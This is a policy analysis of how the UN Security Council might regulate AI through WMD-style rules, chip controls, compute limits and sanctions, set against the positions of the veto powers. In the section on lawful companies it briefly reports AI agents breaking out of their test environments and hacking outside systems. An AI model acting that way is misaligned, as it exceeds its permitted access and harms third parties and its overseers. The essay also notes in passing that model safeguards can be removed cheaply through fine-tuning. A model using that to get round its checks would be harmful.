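Almost every government would accept the ban on support, since few would admit to wanting to help terrorists. But outsiders could check very little, because a government that passed a model to an armed group would do so secretly, with no cargo to intercept. Open models complicate the ban further. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, for anyone to download, so a state that funds such a model makes it available to terrorists along with everyone else. States that fund open models would reject a resolution that treated this as support, but a resolution that didn't would miss the easiest way for a group to get a model.

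The criminal law duty would also be easy to meet, and many states could say their existing WMD laws were enough. The 1540 Committee could check whether a statute existed, as it does now. Catching offenders is harder. A company that hosts a model can look for suspicious requests, but nobody can monitor a model running on a private computer.

Broader offences, such as publishing weights without permission, would run into constitutional limits in some countries. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. The paper still classes limits on open release as a prior restraint, a government barrier to expression before publication, which US courts rarely allow. If an AI resolution left states as much latitude as Resolution 1540 does, the United States could adopt a much weaker rule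 than other states and still claim to have complied.

The third duty, on security and export controls, would do most of the work, and it raises different problems for weights and for chips.

### Weights can be copied

Accounting for nuclear material works because theft leaves a shortfall. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. A state could still require companies to protect unpublished weights with access controls and security audits, and inspectors could check those measures. This would be worth doing for the newest models, which few companies hold.

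A resolution like 1540 would do nothing about model weights that are already public. By 2025 the sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*), and free tools let people run compressed versions on ordinary computers. Users can also remove the safeguards. Gomes cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that this takes minutes and a few dozen training examples.

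Gomes opposes restricting open models, arguing that restrictions push people towards unmonitored channels and leave poorer countries dependent on foreign providers. The concern about dependence is well supported, since only 30 countries have public cloud regions with the graphics processors (GPUs) used for AI. The evidence that restrictions push people towards unmonitored channels is weaker. It includes a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools, but we can infer little from this about what a terrorist group would do if it could not download a capable model. A better argument is that closing the weights does not fully solve the problem, since researchers also broke the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model, for less than 20 cents, through the company's own customisation service. Still, a company can monitor or withdraw such a service,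 which it cannot do with a published file.

### Chips are easier to count

AI also depends on physical goods, which is the most encouraging answer to these difficulties. Few firms make advanced AI chips, and customs officers can inspect shipments of them. Ownership is concentrated too. Gomes puts the US share of the world's GPU cluster performance at about three-quarters and China's at about 15 per cent. Resolution 1540 needed laws from nearly 200 states, many of which had nothing to export. For chips, the few states that produce or host them could enforce many of the controls, with help from customs officers at transit ports.

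Those ports would matter. In 2025 the US Department of Justice broke up a network that had used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Gomes favours building controls into the hardware, so that a chip could produce a verifiable record of what it runs. That would help with future chips but not with the many already in use.

Chip controls also fit terrorists less well than they fit states. Training a frontier model takes a large cluster, but a small group would have no reason to train one if it could download a finished model that runs on far less hardware. Defining the controlled item by compute has the same problem. A control list could borrow the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). But Gomes points out that smaller models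 can fall below that threshold, and that removing a model's safeguards takes almost no compute.

### Where lawful companies fit

Resolution 1540 defines non-state actors as those not acting under the lawful authority of any state. An AI company that obeys its country's laws is arguably not a non-state actor, in which case a ban modelled on paragraphs 1 and 2 would not cover it. On a stricter reading, a company acts under a state's authority only if the state has specifically authorised its work. Most states do not license AI development, so a ban on non-state actors possessing dangerous models could then outlaw much of the industry.

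Some of the most prominent AI incidents of 2026 began inside lawful companies. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Stanciuc writes that Anthropic has reported four cases that summer in which its models reached other organisations' real systems during tests.

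Paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540 avoids relying on the definition of a non-state actor by applying controls to materials, regardless of who holds them. Even a fully licensed chemical manufacturer has to account for the controlled materials it holds. An AI resolution could likewise require states to regulate every developer of sufficiently capable models. Governments would then be accepting rules for a major industry, a much bigger commitment than agreeing to ban terrorism.

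### What an Article 39 determination would need

The Council would have to find a threat to the peace before it could impose such duties under Chapter VII. If the new resolution dealt only with AI-assisted WMD, the Council could rely on its 2004 finding that WMD proliferation is such a threat. Punzi also points to passages in Resolutions 2325 (2016) and 2663 (2022) about non-state actors exploiting rapid advances in science and technology. In September 2026, France made the related argument that AI makes dual-use expertise in biology, chemistry and cyber operations easier to get.

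Rules on frontier AI in general would need a new finding of a threat, which the Council could make whenever it had the votes. It would have to decide whether the threat was a model's capabilities, their spread to particular users, or developers' loss of control over their own systems, and each would justify different rules.

*The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes the implications of AI for Article 39 as "underdeveloped". The Council's founders designed it to respond to identifiable actors, attributable conduct and recognisable threats. AI-enabled conflict often involves private companies and systems that outsiders cannot easily observe, and the Council has no regular source of technical advice about them.

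Difficulty of attribution is a bigger obstacle to sanctions than to general rules like Resolution 1540, which named no culprit. Supporters of 1540 could, however, point to the Tokyo nerve agent attack, September 2001 and the Khan network, while the company incidents of 2026 did far less harm. But waiting for a disaster would defeat the purpose of preventive rules, and Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) warns that some risks may become fully visible only after wide deployment, when they are harder to contain.

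Council members have struggled to agree on much weaker texts. In December 2025 four of them, Denmark, France, Greece and Slovenia, promised in a joint statement to keep following AI's implications for the Council's work. The Stimson Center attributes the statement's cautious wording to disagreement among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that talks in September 2026 on a statement about terrorism became tense, partly over its language on new technology.

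The Center on International Cooperation recommends adapting existing bodies, since the permanent members do not agree enough to create a new one. For non-state actors, the obvious one to adapt is the 1540 Committee. It could use its review, due by December 2027, to ask states how their WMD laws and export controls deal with AI. The Council would not need to make a new finding under Article 39, but a single committee member could block the request.

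## Could the Council enforce limits on AI computing power against states, including its permanent members?

A terrorist group has little reason to train a frontier model, so limits on training would mostly bind states and the companies subject to their laws. The United States and China matter far more than other states because they hold most of the world's AI computing power, and each can veto any Council measure.

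### How proposals would enforce a limit

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. States would also have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, into monitored facilities.

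In training, an H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so sixteen would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while a thousand would need about a month. A state that kept all its larger clusters under monitoring would therefore find it hard to carry out a prohibited training run in secret.

Companies in both countries already train above the limit. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025.

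The limit would also have to keep falling, because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need roughly 10²² FLOP in four years. The draft would ban much of the research behind this progress. It would also let a technical body revise the thresholds and let that body's director make emergency changes for up to 30 days. The Security Council would be poorly suited to keeping the thresholds up to date, since it has not changed its fuel caps on North Korea since 2017 and any permanent member could veto a revision.

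The draft MIRI agreement would create an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, to run it by consensus. If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. Member states could also take such actions on their own. Except in emergencies, they would first try other measures, such as trade restrictions or sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

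Haydn Belfield, a British researcher on AI governance, has proposed enforcing limits through the chip supply instead of the Council. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, a state could not import advanced chips unless an international AI agency had certified that state's rules for frontier AI. Other writers want an agency that, like the IAEA, would inspect states and refer violators to the Council.

| Proposal | Who judges compliance | Main pressure on a violator | Security Council's part |
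|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Executive Council, by consensus | Sanctions by member states, then sabotage or force | One of several steps to try before force |
| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | International AI agency | Loss of access to advanced chips | None needed |
| Agency modelled on the IAEA | The agency's governing board | Whatever the Council agrees to impose | Decides whether there is any penalty |

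### Does referral bring sanctions?

An IAEA-style agency would depend on the Council to act on its referrals. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* that this worked for nuclear weapons. In their account, violations triggered referral to the Council, which "imposed sanctions without requiring additional political negotiation", and no single state could shield a violator.

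The record contradicts both claims. The Council imposed sanctions on North Korea more than thirteen years after the country was first referred to it, and on Iran ten months after the first referral, and it had to negotiate them each time. China and Russia opposed even the latest referral of Iran. The same paper concedes that states with vetoes can shield themselves or their allies.

Their broader point, that automatic penalties work better than discretionary ones, may still be right. They mainly want universities, funders and model repositories to have the power to block military uses of research, and those bodies could make their own penalties automatic. The Council is a bad example of automatic penalties because its members decide case by case whether to impose them.

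### Force without the Council's approval

MIRI's draft would allow member states to use force even if the Council had not approved it. The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, with two main exceptions: the Council can authorise it, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer accept force against a danger that might develop later. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, saying it was preventing a future nuclear threat, the Council unanimously condemned the strike.

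Scher and colleagues base their clause on Article 51, arguing that superintelligence would threaten every state and could arrive too fast for a state to wait. But a training run is not an armed attack, and the disaster they fear could happen without any government intending harm. Their argument is stronger as a case for changing the law than as an interpretation of current law.

States that joined the agreement might consent in advance to strikes on their territory, though lawyers dispute how much such consent can authorize and whether a government could later withdraw it. The draft also covers states that never joined, which would not have consented. Article 103 of the UN Charter would put states' Charter duties ahead of their duties under the agreement.

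The draft's commentary cites precedents such as the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 strikes on Iran. In these cases, powerful states used force against weapons programmes without clear authority from the Council, and the Council did not punish them. The United States took part in all three and could have vetoed any penalty. Such force is therefore likely to go unpunished, even if it is unlawful.

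### Three kinds of violator

The Council could be useful against a state that has no powerful protector. It could make an embargo on chips binding on every UN member, including transit states that had joined no AI agreement, and could authorise force if the embargo failed. Its inspectors oversaw the destruction of most of Iraq's chemical weapons in the 1990s, although that followed Iraq's defeat in a war.

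Even in this case, speed would be a problem. The Council's pressure on Iran took years to produce any limits, whereas a state with a thousand H100s could finish a prohibited run in a month. The Council would then be trying to make that state give up a model it already had and could copy, much as it has tried to make North Korea give up its bombs. MIRI's draft would require a state accused of a violation to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Council could act that quickly if its members wanted to, as in 1990, when it imposed a trade embargo on Iraq four days after the invasion of Kuwait.

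An ally of a permanent member would be much safer from enforcement. Russia and China have blocked new sanctions on North Korea since 2022 and vetoed the monitors for Iran in 2026. The United States has vetoed many resolutions critical of Israel. AI would give the permanent members more reason to protect other states. If a country hosts data centres for American or Chinese companies, sanctions on its chips would also hurt its protector's industry.

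A permanent member can also start protecting a state after voting to sanction it. Russia voted for every North Korea sanctions resolution up to 2017, then bought North Korean shells. A government that supported a chip embargo on a small state might similarly change its mind if it later wanted that state's computing power.

The Council can do almost nothing if a permanent member violates a limit on computing power, because that member can veto sanctions on itself. This case matters most because the United States and China are the countries most able to violate such a limit.

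MIRI's Executive Council would have the same weakness. A short-notice inspection of a suspected site would need consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own facilities. To compensate, the draft has each country run its own verification effort, with full access to the technical body's data. On-site inspectors from both countries would also have to approve any monitored training run. Here the veto helps, since a disagreement would stop the run. But this works only while a country declares its runs and lets the inspectors in. If one country openly refused, the other would be left with sanctions, sabotage and the threat of war.

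### Pressure through chip supply

Governments can put pressure on a state outside the UN, where the veto does not apply. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A few governments could therefore cut off a state's supply of chips without the Council's approval. Both MIRI and Belfield rely on this control over supply, and against most countries it would probably be more effective than a Council resolution.

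A chip embargo would do less against the two leading states, the United States and China. The United States could hardly enforce a limit on itself by withholding its own companies' chips. China has faced US chip controls since 2022, yet Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An embargo also leaves a state with the chips it already holds, so their draft has intelligence agencies and police look for them.

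Chip controls are also part of an economic contest, so they are harder to present as neutral enforcement. The United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the two presidents met in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). China would have little reason to trust a certification scheme if it expected the United States to withhold chips regardless of what the certifiers found.

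### Would snapback or permanent monitors help?

A resolution limiting AI computing power could copy the snapback procedure used for sanctions on Iran. The Council would agree on a chip embargo in advance and suspend it for every state that accepted the limits. If a designated government accused a state of serious violations, the embargo on that state would return unless the Council voted to keep it suspended.

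The first difficulty is getting a snapback clause adopted. Russia and China accepted one against Iran, which has no veto. If the clause also covered the permanent members, any one of them could restore sanctions on any other, and all five would have to vote for it or abstain. Exempting them would make the clause easier to pass but would leave out the United States and China, which have most of the compute.

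Snapback also gives a lot of power to whoever can trigger it. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger it two years after leaving the Iran deal. Nearly all the other members objected that it was no longer a participant, and the Council did not act on the request. An AI version would need a clear rule on who could make an accusation and what evidence they must present, perhaps a finding by an independent agency. States can also refuse to apply sanctions that have legally returned, as Russia and China did with those on Iran in 2025.

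Giving monitors a mandate with no renewal date would prevent a single permanent member from ending their work with a veto. Russia ended the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea by vetoing its yearly renewal. If the panel's mandate had been permanent, ending it would have taken a new resolution, which the United States, France or the United Kingdom could have vetoed.

Permanent monitors could still run out of staff, money or access. The revived panel for Iran never started work because the Council did not approve its experts. The Council's weapons inspectors in Iraq did not need yearly renewal, but they left in 1998 after Iraq stopped cooperating. A separate treaty agency would be better protected because the Council could not close it, but it would still need governments to let its inspectors in, as the IAEA has found at Iran's bombed sites.

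### Where the permanent five stand

Each of these designs needs at least the acquiescence of all five permanent members. The United Kingdom convened the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, where Russia questioned whether the subject belonged before the Council. The United States held another meeting in December 2024 and South Korea a third in September 2025.

France convened the most important Council meeting on AI so far, on 23 September 2026. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. In a Chinese-language report for Xinhua, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, Shang and Tan (2026) summarise what each permanent member told the Council.

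France's foreign minister went furthest, urging states to write rules together within the UN, strengthen oversight and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. But the day before, President Emmanuel Macron had told the General Assembly that every region should develop its own compute and models, and the capacity to audit the models it uses (Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)). A low limit on training would be hard to reconcile with expanding computing power in every region.

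The British foreign secretary called for transparency from AI companies, better preparation for accidents and government action to make AI safe. He argued that countries would get AI's full benefits only with regulation. These statements do not commit the United Kingdom to having the Council enforce such regulation.

The United States opposed international control. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and told the Council that rapid progress was no reason to pause. In his speech to the General Assembly, President Trump had rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He added that the United States would encourage the technology, "not rein it in".

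China took nearly the opposite position on the UN's role. It called for shared global governance (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026), and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes it as open to international oversight within the UN framework. Its ambassador also insisted on giving development and security equal weight. China gives up little by supporting a UN role while the United States is blocking one, so this support is weak evidence that China would accept a binding limit on its own companies.

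Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls. It accepted international dialogue only if it was between governments and worked by consensus, which would give every participant a veto.

When the Council returned to technology and conflict on 24 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier AI, common methods for verifying risks, and a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). For this cooperation, he pointed to two newer UN bodies, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, neither of which can impose sanctions.

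### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States rejects global rules but has made a narrower arrangement with China. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese government calling it the AI Dialogue.

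US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US and China would also use the dialogue to share testing methods (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

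Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation at the same gathering, and the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

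None of this limits training or allows inspections. It resembles the early steps in MIRI's suggested path to a treaty, which starts with a joint statement about what the two countries will not use AI for, then adds secure communication channels, and later turns to verified limits. The United States and the Soviet Union followed a similar order, opening their crisis hotline in 1963 and signing their first agreements to limit nuclear arms in 1972. But many channels never lead to further agreements, and AI may develop too quickly for governments to take nine years.

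### Could a shared fear of AI overcome the veto?

A permanent member may choose not to use its veto. Between 2006 and 2017, China and Russia voted for ten rounds of sanctions on North Korea, even though China was its ally and main trading partner, because they also did not want a nuclear-armed North Korea or the instability it could bring. If the five permanent members came to fear losing control of AI as much, they could agree on limits too. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist today but expect it to appear once leaders understand the danger. MIRI adds that a crisis or near miss could change minds quickly.

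The sanctions on North Korea are good evidence that the veto does not make Council action impossible, but they are less convincing as evidence that the Council would limit computing power. They required the permanent five to give up some trade with a small, poor country. A compute limit would require the United States and China to restrict some of their own most valuable companies, and each might fear the other's lead more than the technology.

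Agreeing on a danger is also easier than agreeing on enforcement. At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed that Iran must never have a nuclear weapon, according to the White House statement in Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. About a week earlier, China had joined Russia in vetoing the experts meant to monitor the sanctions on Iran.

Agreement may not last. The consensus on North Korea lasted about eleven years, while MIRI's proposed halt might have to last for decades. The sanctions on North Korea outlived the consensus because they had no end date, and a compute limit with no end date could also outlive the agreement behind it. But without monitors that all sides accepted, each government would have to rely on its own intelligence services to judge whether its rivals were complying, and would be tempted to resume training if it suspected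 they were not.
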